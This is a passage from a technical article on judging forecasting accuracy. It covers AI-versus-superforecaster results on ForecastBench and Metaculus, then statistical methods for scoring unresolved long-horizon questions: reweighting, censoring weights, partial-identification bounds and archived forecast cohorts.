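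The main leaderboard gives the two kinds of question equal weight, so having more resolved data-series questions doesn't by itself skew the overall score. But equal weights don't correct for short horizons within each kind, and they suit only a user who cares about both kinds equally. On market questions alone, the superforecasters led the best AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8. These scores are on the Brier Index, the 0–100 scale described earlier, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in March in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

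Good Judgment also argued that the 2024 exercise didn't show superforecasters at their best. They had many questions and little time, and they didn't work in teams. These limits matter more to someone deciding whether to hire a team of superforecasters than to someone who only wants to know whether a model is as good as a capable person working alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced on 16 July that the gap had probably closed. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the overall accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The Institute considered this significant because market questions often need judgement about novel events, while models have an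 advantage in looking up data and working out base rates.

The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value here is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large in one direction if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None is small enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, since a real difference could go undetected in a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time. "Likely parity" is a fair summary for the benchmark's mix of questions, but it doesn't extend to every kind of question in the mix, let alone to kinds outside it.

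Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published on 24 July, repeated the complaint about the old human forecasts and questioned the label "market questions". The Institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. People bet on both, but a forecaster can approach them with sports and climate databases. This is a good objection to reading the market column as a test of judgement about one-off events. In the two-by-two table, the column for one-off events also contains data-series questions, so the benchmark could miss a reversal between the two kinds of question.

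Good Judgment also asked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. It cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment said Superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, their Brier score was 0 compared with the market's 0.0064, a small gain from one decision.

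### Comparing both sides with the market

In August, Dominus tested the question about prices on 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. The adjusted score on these questions already compares an entry with the market, so Dominus tested whether each entry's average differed from zero.

| | Average Brier score relative to the market price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
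| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Negative numbers are better. No entry demonstrably beat the market price, although each interval, taken alone, suggests a real advantage. When 527 entries are tested, some will look better than the market by luck. According to Dominus, 437 entries did clearly worse than the price, which leaves 90 that might be equal to it. If all 90 were equal to it, about two would come out clearly ahead by chance, and two did. To pass the correction for multiple tests that Dominus used, an entry would need a p-value of about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

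Dominus argues that these two p-values are still worth reading without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard, which was based on many of the same questions. The table also doesn't show which of the two is better, because the gap between them is under 0.005 and each interval is more than 0.03 wide.

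Dominus's headline finding, that 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given, also needs a correction. The adjusted score uses the price on the day forecasts were due, but the price in the instructions was ten days older. On the 3,175 questions where both are known, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Some entries could therefore have beaten the price they were given and still lost to the newer one. Dominus estimates that copying the older price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored higher. Dominus didn't test how many of those 69 were lucky. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can look it up.

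The post is pseudonymous and unreviewed, and its counts need an independent check against the benchmark's public files. Its arithmetic is consistent. Subtracting the superforecasters' margin of 0.0173 from the market questions' average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to the 75.6 on the leaderboard. Dominus's count of 90 market questions in the 2024 human round is harder to reconcile with slides by Karger and colleagues, which list 76 in their comparison of people and models, where open questions were scored provisionally against the crowd's forecast.

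By August 2026, 57 of the 90 had resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on them and the market 0.1003. The other 33 were still open after two years, so they include the longest questions in the set. If the superforecasters do 0.030 worse than the market on those 33, their lead across all 90 will disappear. Some of the 57 may also be by-date questions that resolved Yes early, and that would favour the side that gave higher probabilities.

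The market questions also tend to be lopsided. Dominus found that half had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the true probability is p and the market price is m, a forecaster who knows p can expect to beat the price by (p − m)². This advantage is 0.0004 when the true probability is 1% and the market price is 3%, but over fifty times as large, 0.0225, when the true probability is 45% and the price is 30%. A forecaster with excellent judgement on uncertain events can therefore look only slightly better than the market when half the questions are nearly settled.

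The superforecasters' questions were less often near-certain than those the AI systems answered, which could have distorted the comparison. Dominus estimated the effect using the 90 strongest entries and found that adjusting for the difference widened the superforecasters' margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

Access to the price made a much larger difference. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 they could have scored by copying the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices and referred to them in some of their written explanations.

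*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) estimates how much information forecasters add beyond the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the models added close to nothing, and their contribution did not grow with model size. In the only round with human forecasts available, the superforecasters added more than ten times as much. This preprint is also unreviewed, and its human result comes from the same 2024 round, so it doesn't independently confirm the superforecasters' margin. But it does suggest that forecasters with similar scores can differ in how much they add beyond the price, which would matter on questions without a market.

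Comparing published scores from different months can also mislead. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its resolved market questions to each adjusted score before converting it to the index. Between April and August this average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077, according to Dominus, and the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although they had made no new forecasts. The change in average difficulty also affects ratios. In April Good Judgment said the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', but with August's average difficulty the same gap would have been about 33%. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted scores themselves because they avoid both problems.

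### Testing people and models on the same questions

A simpler solution is to have people and models answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus does this in its seasonal tournaments, where a team of professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the AI team's average score against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

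| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in these tournaments as evidence against parity, but that lead has since almost disappeared. Good Judgment also noted that the questions are all short-term. The results therefore support the claim of parity on short-term questions, without relying on a difficulty adjustment, but they don't test it on long-term ones.

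The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round on ForecastBench for autumn 2026. It doesn't appear to have published results by early December, and on 19 November Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still linked to the July announcement. A new round will replace the two-year-old forecasts, but at first only its shortest questions will have answers. The five-year comparison the housing adviser needs would have to wait until 2031.

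### How much accuracy varies by subject

A question's subject might matter as much as whether it is about a data series or a one-off event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the post that prompted the Institute's July announcement, guessed that AI systems were very slightly better than top people at finance and very slightly worse at everything else. If that guess is right, this would be a reversal like the one in the two-by-two table.

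Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, measured how models' accuracy differed between subjects. They took questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold dated January to July 2025, removed personal and trivial ones, and sampled 25 in each of six subjects. Four models answered Yes or No and stated their confidence, without access to search. The table shows how often each model was right.

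| Subject | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Politics | 68% | 64% | 72% | 64% |
| Technology | 68% | 64% | 72% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| Sport | 48% | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Finance | 44% | 48% | 40% | 56% |

The four models averaged 85% on geopolitics and 47% on finance, a gap too large to be explained by luck even with 25 questions in each subject. The gap comes mainly from the questions rather than from differences between the models, since all four did well on geopolitics and badly on finance. The high geopolitics scores may not reflect an understanding of the subject, because always answering No would also have scored well if most of the questions were about dramatic events that didn't happen.

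The evidence that the models' relative performance depends on the subject is weaker. GPT-4.1 was the best model on geopolitics and the worst on finance, while GPT-5 was the best on finance and the worst on entertainment. But each subject had only 25 questions. GPT-4.1 led on geopolitics by one question and trailed GPT-5 on finance by four, or 16 percentage points. Several hundred questions per subject would show whether these reversals are real.

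The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but has a Brier score of 0.40 on them. A forecaster who picks the more likely side scores at most 0.25 when right and at most 1 when wrong, so the worst possible score at 88% accuracy is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The reported score probably exceeds this limit because the model sometimes gave its confidence in its own answer and the scoring treated that number as the probability of Yes. A confident, correct No would then be scored as a confident mistake.

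Giving the models news to read also changed their ranking. When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news snippets per question, GPT-4.1 went from last to first on finance, rising from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The models all date from 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems, but the test could be repeated with any new model.

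For policy questions, the most relevant evidence that the gap between forecasters depends on the kind of question comes from conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to rents if the housing law passes. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the Institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were working on an experiment to measure the gap. Until the results are in, the adviser has little reason to assume that parity on ForecastBench applies to her questions.

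## Reweighting the scored questions to resemble the target

An evaluator whose resolved set has too few long questions can count the long ones more heavily. If they make up 5% of the resolved set but 30% of the target, each one gets a weight of six. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey. The method only works for a kind of question if some questions of that kind have resolved, and it usually makes the score less precise.

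### The procedure

Suppose the satellite insurer from the first section is considering a forecaster with 1,000 resolved questions. The insurer lists the questions it expects to ask, then sorts both those and the resolved questions by horizon.

| Horizon | Resolved questions | Share of resolved set | Share of target | Weight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 700 | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
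| 3 to 12 months | 250 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 1 to 3 years | 50 | 5% | 30% | 6 | 0.20 |
| Over 3 years | 0 | 0% | 40% | None | Unknown |

Each weight is the share of the target divided by the share of the resolved set. If w is a question's weight and L is the forecaster's Brier score on it, then

weighted score = sum of (w × L) / sum of w

The raw average of the 1,000 scores is 0.1175. After weighting, the 700 questions with the shortest horizons count as 100, the next 250 as 200 and the 50 with the longest horizons as 300. The weighted score is (100 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.15 + 300 × 0.20) / 600, or about 0.167, which is 42% worse than the raw average. The weighted score describes only the 60% of the insurer's questions with horizons of up to three years, because there are no scores to weight for the other 40%.

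The evaluator should sort questions only by features known when the questions were asked, such as horizon, subject, type of source, and whether the question is by-date or fixed-date. The final number of forecasters is a bad choice because a question can attract a crowd when the event looks likely. The forecaster's first stated probability is a good choice because it exists for open questions too. The evaluator still has to apply the cutoff rule first, because weighting can't supply No resolutions that haven't arrived yet. In the Metaculus data behind *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025), only 1.7% of 2,018 events violated this rule by having deadlines after the data collection, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve.

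Each feature added to a table divides the questions among more cells, leaving fewer in each. Four horizons, eight subjects and two types of question make 64 cells, and the 50 resolved questions with the longest horizons would be spread over 16 of them, an average of about three per cell. The evaluator can instead combine the target list and the resolved set and fit a model that predicts which one a question came from. Each question's weight is the odds that it came from the target list. If the insurer's list also had 1,000 questions, 300 of them would have horizons of one to three years, compared with 50 in the resolved set. The model would give such a question a 300 in 350 chance of being from the target list, which is odds of six to one, the same weight as before.

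Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of cases differs between two sets but cases with the same features behave alike in both. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira analysed the use of weights to fit a model that would predict well on the new mix. Sugiyama and colleagues later used the same weights to test models because, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), testing on held-out data gives a biased estimate of the error when the mix of cases changes. An evaluator who scores a forecaster on the wrong mix of questions has the same problem.

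The target shares are estimates. If 30% of the insurer's questions had horizons of 3 to 12 months and 20% had horizons of one to three years, instead of the other way round, the weighted score would be 0.158. It's therefore worth reporting the weighted score for two or three plausible target lists.

### When the weighted score is right

The weighted score is unbiased for the covered part of the target under two assumptions. The first is that, among questions with the same chosen features, whether a question has resolved is unrelated to the forecaster's score on it. The covariance between resolving and the score, discussed in the first section, is then zero within each group, so the resolved questions in a group can represent the rest. The second assumption is overlap.

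The first assumption fails if the evaluator leaves out a feature that matters. Suppose 40 of the 50 longest resolved questions were about launches, on which the forecaster scored 0.175, and ten were about regulation, on which the forecaster was overconfident and scored 0.30. Together they average 0.20. If half of the insurer's questions at this horizon are about regulation, the right average is about 0.24, and the weighted score should be 0.185 instead of 0.167. Weighting by subject as well corrects this, but the ten regulation questions then represent 15% of the target, and each gets a weight of 15.

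Nobody can test this assumption against the missing scores at the time of evaluation. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, proves that a survey's own data cannot refute the corresponding assumption about missing answers. An evaluator has to defend the assumption about scores by arguing that the features cover whatever affects both accuracy and resolution. The insurer could, for example, ask somebody who hasn't seen the scores to read 20 open questions and 20 resolved ones from the same group and look for differences.

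The resolved set shows where overlap fails. In the insurer's case, overlap fails for 40% of the target and barely holds for horizons of one to three years.

### What weighting costs in precision

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision. The usual formula, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes as a popular heuristic, is

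effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

For the insurer this is 600² / 1,974, or about 182. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in earlier sections, the margin of error is about ±0.012 for the raw score and ±0.029 for the weighted one. The raw score's smaller margin applies to a mix of questions the insurer doesn't have.

The 50 questions with the longest horizons account for about 91% of the variance of the weighted score. Adding 1,000 questions with horizons under three months would raise the effective sample size only from 182 to 183, while adding 50 with horizons of one to three years would raise it to 335. An evaluator with a limited budget for resolving questions should therefore spend it on those with long horizons.

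The formula assumes that scores vary equally in every group. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the longest group and 0.2 for the others, the margin becomes ±0.042. Resampling the questions many times and recomputing the weighted score each time avoids this assumption. Questions that depend on the same event, such as several about one rocket, should stay together in the resampling, because their forecasts are likely to be wrong together.

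A medical example shows how unstable the result can become. Doctors usually take a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so researchers who judge the scan by the biopsied patients get a distorted picture, known as *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction. It takes the disease rate among biopsied patients with a given scan result and applies it to all patients with that result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical group of 500 patients:

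| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The corrected estimate is 67 of about 117, or 57%. A biopsy corresponds to a question resolving, and the scan result to the features used for weighting. The method can also use more than one feature, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension to three screening tests.

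The estimate of 57% depends heavily on the five diseased patients with normal scans. With two instead of five it would have been 77%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected results were about as precise as those from a fully tested study of 100 people. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when the crucial group has very few cases. In one published study with 32 such cases, changing the number to 25 or 40 moved the estimate by only three percentage points.

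The insurer's 50 longest questions play the same role as the diseased patients with normal scans. If the forecaster had said 90% instead of 20% on one of these questions and the event hadn't happened, the weighted score would be worse by 0.0077. The same mistake on one of the 700 shortest questions would worsen it by 0.0002.

Shimodaira proposed a compromise: raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full weights, and 0 gives the raw average. With a power of one half, the insurer's effective sample size rises to about 620 and the score becomes 0.138. But that score is for a mix with 20% of its questions in the longest covered group, while 50% of the insurer's covered questions are in that group.

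This compromise is worse for the insurer, because it adds a bias of 0.028 to reduce a standard error of only 0.015. The compromise would be better if each group had a tenth as many questions, because the full weights would then have a typical error of about 0.047, compared with 0.038 for the compromise, including its bias. A simulation in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) shows the same trade-off. With 200 observations from the wrong population, an unweighted analysis was clearly biased. Exact weights gave the right answer on average, but their estimates varied more than those from deliberately inexact weights.

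### Weights for questions still under observation

An evaluator can sometimes use a method from medical statistics to recover the by-date questions that resolved Yes early, which the cutoff rule discards. Researchers who predict five-year survival don't know the outcome for *censored* patients, such as those who joined the study two years ago and are still alive. Dropping them would leave too large a share of patients who died early, just as scoring only resolved by-date questions leaves too large a share of early Yeses.

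Graf and colleagues adapted the Brier score to censored patients in 1999. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, explain how the weights work. Let G(t) be the probability that a patient is still under observation t years after joining. To score predictions for year t, researchers use these weights:

- Patients alive at year t get 1 / G(t).
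- Patients who died earlier get 1 / G at the time of death.
- Patients who dropped out of observation before year t get zero.

For a forecasting version, suppose a platform opened 100 two-year questions three years ago and another 100 one year ago. In each batch, ten events happen in the first year, ten in the second and 80 not at all. A forecaster who says 20% every time should score 0.16. Today, all the questions in the older batch have resolved, but only ten in the younger batch have, all of them Yes. The forecaster's average score over these 110 questions is 0.20, which is too high.

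All 200 questions have been open for at least a year, so G is 1 for the first year and each of that year's 20 Yeses counts once. Only half have been open for two years, so G falls to 0.5, and the ten second-year Yeses and the 80 Nos each count twice. The weighted set has 40 Yeses and 160 Nos, and the score returns to 0.16. The cutoff rule gives the same score from the older batch alone, but weighting is slightly more precise because it also uses the ten Yeses from the newer batch.

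These weights depend on when the event happened, which would normally cause bias. They work here because some questions have been open for the full two years and can represent the younger ones. The method fails two years into the ten-year example from the section on cutoffs, because it would require dividing by G(10), which is zero.

A forecasting platform can calculate G from the dates on which its questions opened, whereas medical researchers have to estimate it because they may not know why patients leave a study. But the method also assumes that old and new questions are alike. Prince and colleagues warn that using a single G for everybody can bias the score when patients' characteristics affect how long they stay under observation. If a platform used to ask mostly about elections and now asks mostly about AI, it needs a separate G for each subject.

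### Bounds for the questions nothing covers

Although 40% of the insurer's questions have no resolved counterpart, the evaluator can still calculate the best and worst possible average score. Manski (1989) observed in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* that an average with some outcomes missing has a smallest and a largest possible value if each outcome does. Brier scores lie between 0 and 1. In the example from the first section, 60 of 100 questions had resolved with an average of 0.10, so the average over all 100 must be between 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. The width of this interval equals the share of missing scores, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, and resolving more questions of the kinds already covered doesn't reduce the insurer's missing 40%.

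The insurer's covered questions contribute 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.10 to the average over the whole target. The others contribute between 0 and 0.40, so the Brier score for the whole target is between 0.10 and 0.50. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses the same method to estimate how well reviewers would suit papers under a new way of assigning them. It fills in first the lowest and then the highest possible rating for each assignment on which the existing system provides no data.

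Such wide intervals can be frustrating. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. Adding assumptions makes them narrower, but Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the interval. For the insurer, the results would be:

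| Assumption about horizons over three years | Brier score for the whole target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| On average, no worse than always saying 50% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Within 0.05 of the score at one to three years | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Same as the score at one to three years | 0.18 |

Even the first row relies on the weighting assumption for the covered 60%. Without it, the range would be 0 to 1, because none of the insurer's own questions has resolved. Sampling error in the covered scores extends the first two intervals by about 0.015 at each end.

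A confident forecaster can do worse than a coin flip, as the Metaculus Community Prediction did on the eight questions it forecast five years before they resolved. Many people would overlook this and accept the second row, since a coin flip seems easy to beat.

The third row assumes that accuracy changes by at most 0.05 between neighbouring groups. That limit comes from the insurer's table, in which the score rises by 0.05 from each group to the next. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops this kind of limit for judging a new decision rule with data from an old one that never took some of the new rule's actions. It isn't safe to assume instead that slower-resolving questions are always harder, since PredictionBook's scores improved at longer range.

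The forecaster's stated probabilities can narrow the interval without any assumption about skill. A 30% forecast will score 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If all the forecasts for horizons over three years lie between 30% and 70%, each will score between 0.09 and 0.49, and the score for the whole target will be between about 0.14 and 0.30.

This helps even more when the insurer is choosing between two forecasters. Suppose A says 30% and B says 35% on every question with a horizon over three years. A's score minus B's will be +0.0675 on each Yes and −0.0325 on each No. These questions carry 40% of the weight, so they can change the overall difference by between −0.013 and +0.027. If A's weighted score on the covered questions is better by 0.05, those questions contribute 0.030 to A's overall lead, and no set of outcomes on the longer questions can reverse it. The insurer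 would still have to allow for sampling error in the 0.05, but it could compare the two forecasters much more confidently than it could state either one's accuracy.

### Extrapolating with a fitted model

The insurer might prefer a single number to an interval. The analyst can always produce one by fitting a curve to the scores at horizons that have resolved and extending it to those that haven't. This requires assuming whether accuracy falls steadily, levels off or improves at longer horizons, and the data may not show which assumption is right. Weighting doesn't require this assumption because it uses only the average score of each kind of question.

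Suppose the resolved questions have typical horizons of 1.5, 7.5 and 24 months, and the uncovered ones have horizons of about five years. Three simple rules roughly fit the resolved scores. The first uses the score of the longest resolved group for all longer horizons. The second adds a fixed amount to the score each time the horizon doubles, and the third adds a fixed amount for each extra month.

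The analyst can test these rules by setting aside the scored questions with the longest horizons and predicting their score from the rest. In this example, the analyst would use the 950 questions with horizons under a year to predict the score on the other 50, then compare the prediction with the actual score of 0.20.

| Rule | Predicted score at one to three years | Error | Predicted score at five years, using all groups | Resulting score for the whole target |
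|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the longest shorter group | 0.15 | 0.05 too low (margin ±0.06) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Equal increase per doubling | 0.19 | 0.01 too low (margin ±0.07) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Equal increase per month | 0.29 | 0.09 too high (margin ±0.12) | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The doubling rule comes closest, but all the errors are within the margin, so the test doesn't rule out any of the three rules. With 200 questions in the longest group instead of 50, an error of 0.05 would be enough to reject the first rule. The monthly rule has a separate problem, because its predictions pass 0.25 after about two and a half years, and a calibrated forecaster can't expect to score worse than that at any distance.

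A rule that passes the test may still fail at longer horizons. Extrapolating from questions that resolve in months to those that resolve in two years is a smaller step than extrapolating from two years to five, and the forecaster may have no useful knowledge beyond some point between two and five years. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* shows the risk. It fitted two curves to the Metaculus data about equally badly, but their estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance differed by more than three years.

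Weights also help in fitting the curve. Because 700 of the insurer's 1,000 questions resolve quickly, an unweighted fit mostly follows those. That does no harm if the curve has the right shape, but if it doesn't, giving more weight to the longest groups at least makes it fit best near the horizons the insurer cares about. Beyond the last resolved group, a sensible report would give the model's prediction alongside the bounds, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of curve.

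A platform with a long history can also test the weighting in hindsight. For example, it could take only the questions whose deadlines had passed by January 2023 and weight them to resemble the questions that were open then and had deadlines before 2026. Comparing the weighted score with the eventual score on the open questions would show whether weighting had removed the bias, and repeating the test for several starting dates would show how reliably it does so. The test works less well for AI systems, because few have made forecasts for that long without changing.

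### Use on forecasting data

These methods are standard in other fields, but few published studies apply them to forecasting records. No major platform or AI benchmark appears to publish a score weighted to match a list of target questions. ForecastBench gives equal weight to its two kinds of question, which is a simple form of reweighting, but that mix doesn't represent any particular user's questions. Dominus reweighted its market questions by price to check a comparison between people and AI systems.

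The most thorough example is Hoga and Lehmann's study of Metaculus, which used weights to make fixed-date and by-date questions cover similar subjects. They used each question's topic labels to estimate the probability that it was by-date or fixed-date, then weighted it by 1 divided by the estimated probability of its actual type. To check the weights, they compared how often each topic appeared in each forecaster's fixed-date and by-date predictions. Weighting made the differences much smaller. An evaluator who weights a resolved set should compare its topics with the target's in the same way.

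The weights barely changed their main result. The calibration slope was 0.131 lower for by-date questions than for fixed-date questions before weighting, and 0.129 lower after. This makes their conclusion more credible, but weighting could still change a Brier score a lot, because a Brier score depends on the mix of questions even when calibration doesn't.

Hoga and Lehmann also repeated the analysis on 221 resampled versions of the data, re-estimating the weights each time, and found that uncertainty about the weights added almost nothing to the overall uncertainty. But they had topic labels for every question in both groups. An evaluator who has to guess what users will ask over the next five years can't expect the weights to be so certain.

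Some topics in Hoga and Lehmann's data occurred with only one type of question. Questions labelled Microsoft or Twitter were all by-date, for example, and those labelled Liz Truss were all fixed-date. The model gave such questions a weight of about one, which kept them in the analysis but couldn't balance them against questions of the other type on the same topic. Hoga and Lehmann consider this harmless for their comparison. It would be more serious for an evaluator weighting resolved questions to resemble a target set, because a topic that occurs only in the target has no scores. The software would still produce a weight for every resolved question and a plausible overall score, so the evaluator has to check for missing topics before fitting the model.

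## Testing at the horizon that matters

If none of the resolved questions ran for five years, an evaluator can't get a five-year score by reweighting those questions. The evaluator needs five-year forecasts with known answers, and can get them by recording forecasts today and waiting, looking up forecasts that people made decades ago, or putting old questions to a language model whose training text ends before the answers existed. The last two methods give results now, but only waiting tests the forecaster people want to use.

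### Recording forecasts and waiting

An *archived cohort* is a set of questions that several forecasters answer on the same day and that evaluators score on dates fixed in advance. Suppose the housing adviser starts one in October 2026 with colleagues from other ministries. They pool the questions they expect to ask over the next few years and draw 200 at random, so that awkward questions are as likely to be chosen as convenient ones. They reword each question until it can be resolved, and list any they have to abandon.

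Then they collect forecasts from every person and AI system they might rely on, along with simple baselines such as the base rate and a forecast that nothing will change. They save each AI system's version, instructions and search results, because nobody will be able to reconstruct them later.

If 40 of the questions have a deadline after one year, 60 after three years, 60 after five and 40 after ten, the published record might look like this:

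| Scoring date | Questions due so far | Annulled so far | Scored | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 40 | 2 | 38 | 80% |
| October 2029 | 100 | 7 | 93 | 50% |
| October 2031 | 160 | 14 | 146 | 20% |
| October 2036 | 200 | 22 | 178 | 0% |

Readers of the 2027 score can see that it covers about a fifth of the cohort. Under the cutoff rule, a question with a 2031 deadline counts as open until 2031 even if its event happens in 2028. If most of the 22 annulled questions were vague, the final score covers clearer questions than the ministries set out to ask.

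The forecasts are cheap. The ministries would spend more on writing the questions and making sure that somebody is still responsible for resolving them in 2036.

In 2031 the adviser will have a sound five-year score for the AI systems of 2026, but hardly anyone will still be using them. She could also test whether the forecasters who did best on the one-year questions did best on the five-year ones, a result that would stay useful for longer. If that held in several cohorts, she could choose a new system by its one-year record with more confidence. This test requires dozens of forecasters, with a new cohort every year or so rather than a single large one.

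Some collections of long-range questions already exist. For Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, 20 professional forecasters and participants in a public tournament predicted measures of technology, development and social progress over the next century. The site Our World in Data supplies the measures, so every question has past data. The collection will eventually show how well people forecast long data series, but it won't cover one-off events like the repeal of a law.

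### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) investigated how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought the ideal study would test several methods on many long-range questions, but each round would take at least ten years. He therefore searched for old forecasts that he could check immediately, and found that he could learn little from them.

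Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but their numbers differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

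Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The studies also usually lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the trend, so a run of correct forecasts might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies went back to check the forecasts, so he doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be careful.

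The adviser's cohort can avoid most of these problems if its designers deal with them at the start. They should name a second source for each question in case the first stops publishing, and record the baselines on the same day as the forecasts. Muehlhauser also raises a problem they can't fix. Researchers choose questions that have clear answers and base rates, but his own organisation wrote most of its forecasts quickly, about things that were hard to define, so he wasn't sure that even a well-run study would be very relevant to them.

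He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to what he needed. Most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, but an earlier Tetlock project included some 25-year forecasts, most of which were due to resolve by 2022.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored long-range forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. The 13 forecasters in 1988 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21 and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the others were highly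 educated generalists.

The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons, along with the area under the curve (AUC) from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

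| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at each horizon | 42 | 40 |
| Yes within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score, generalists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| AUC at 5 and 25 years, specialists | 0.98 and 0.97 | about 0.86 and 0.75 |
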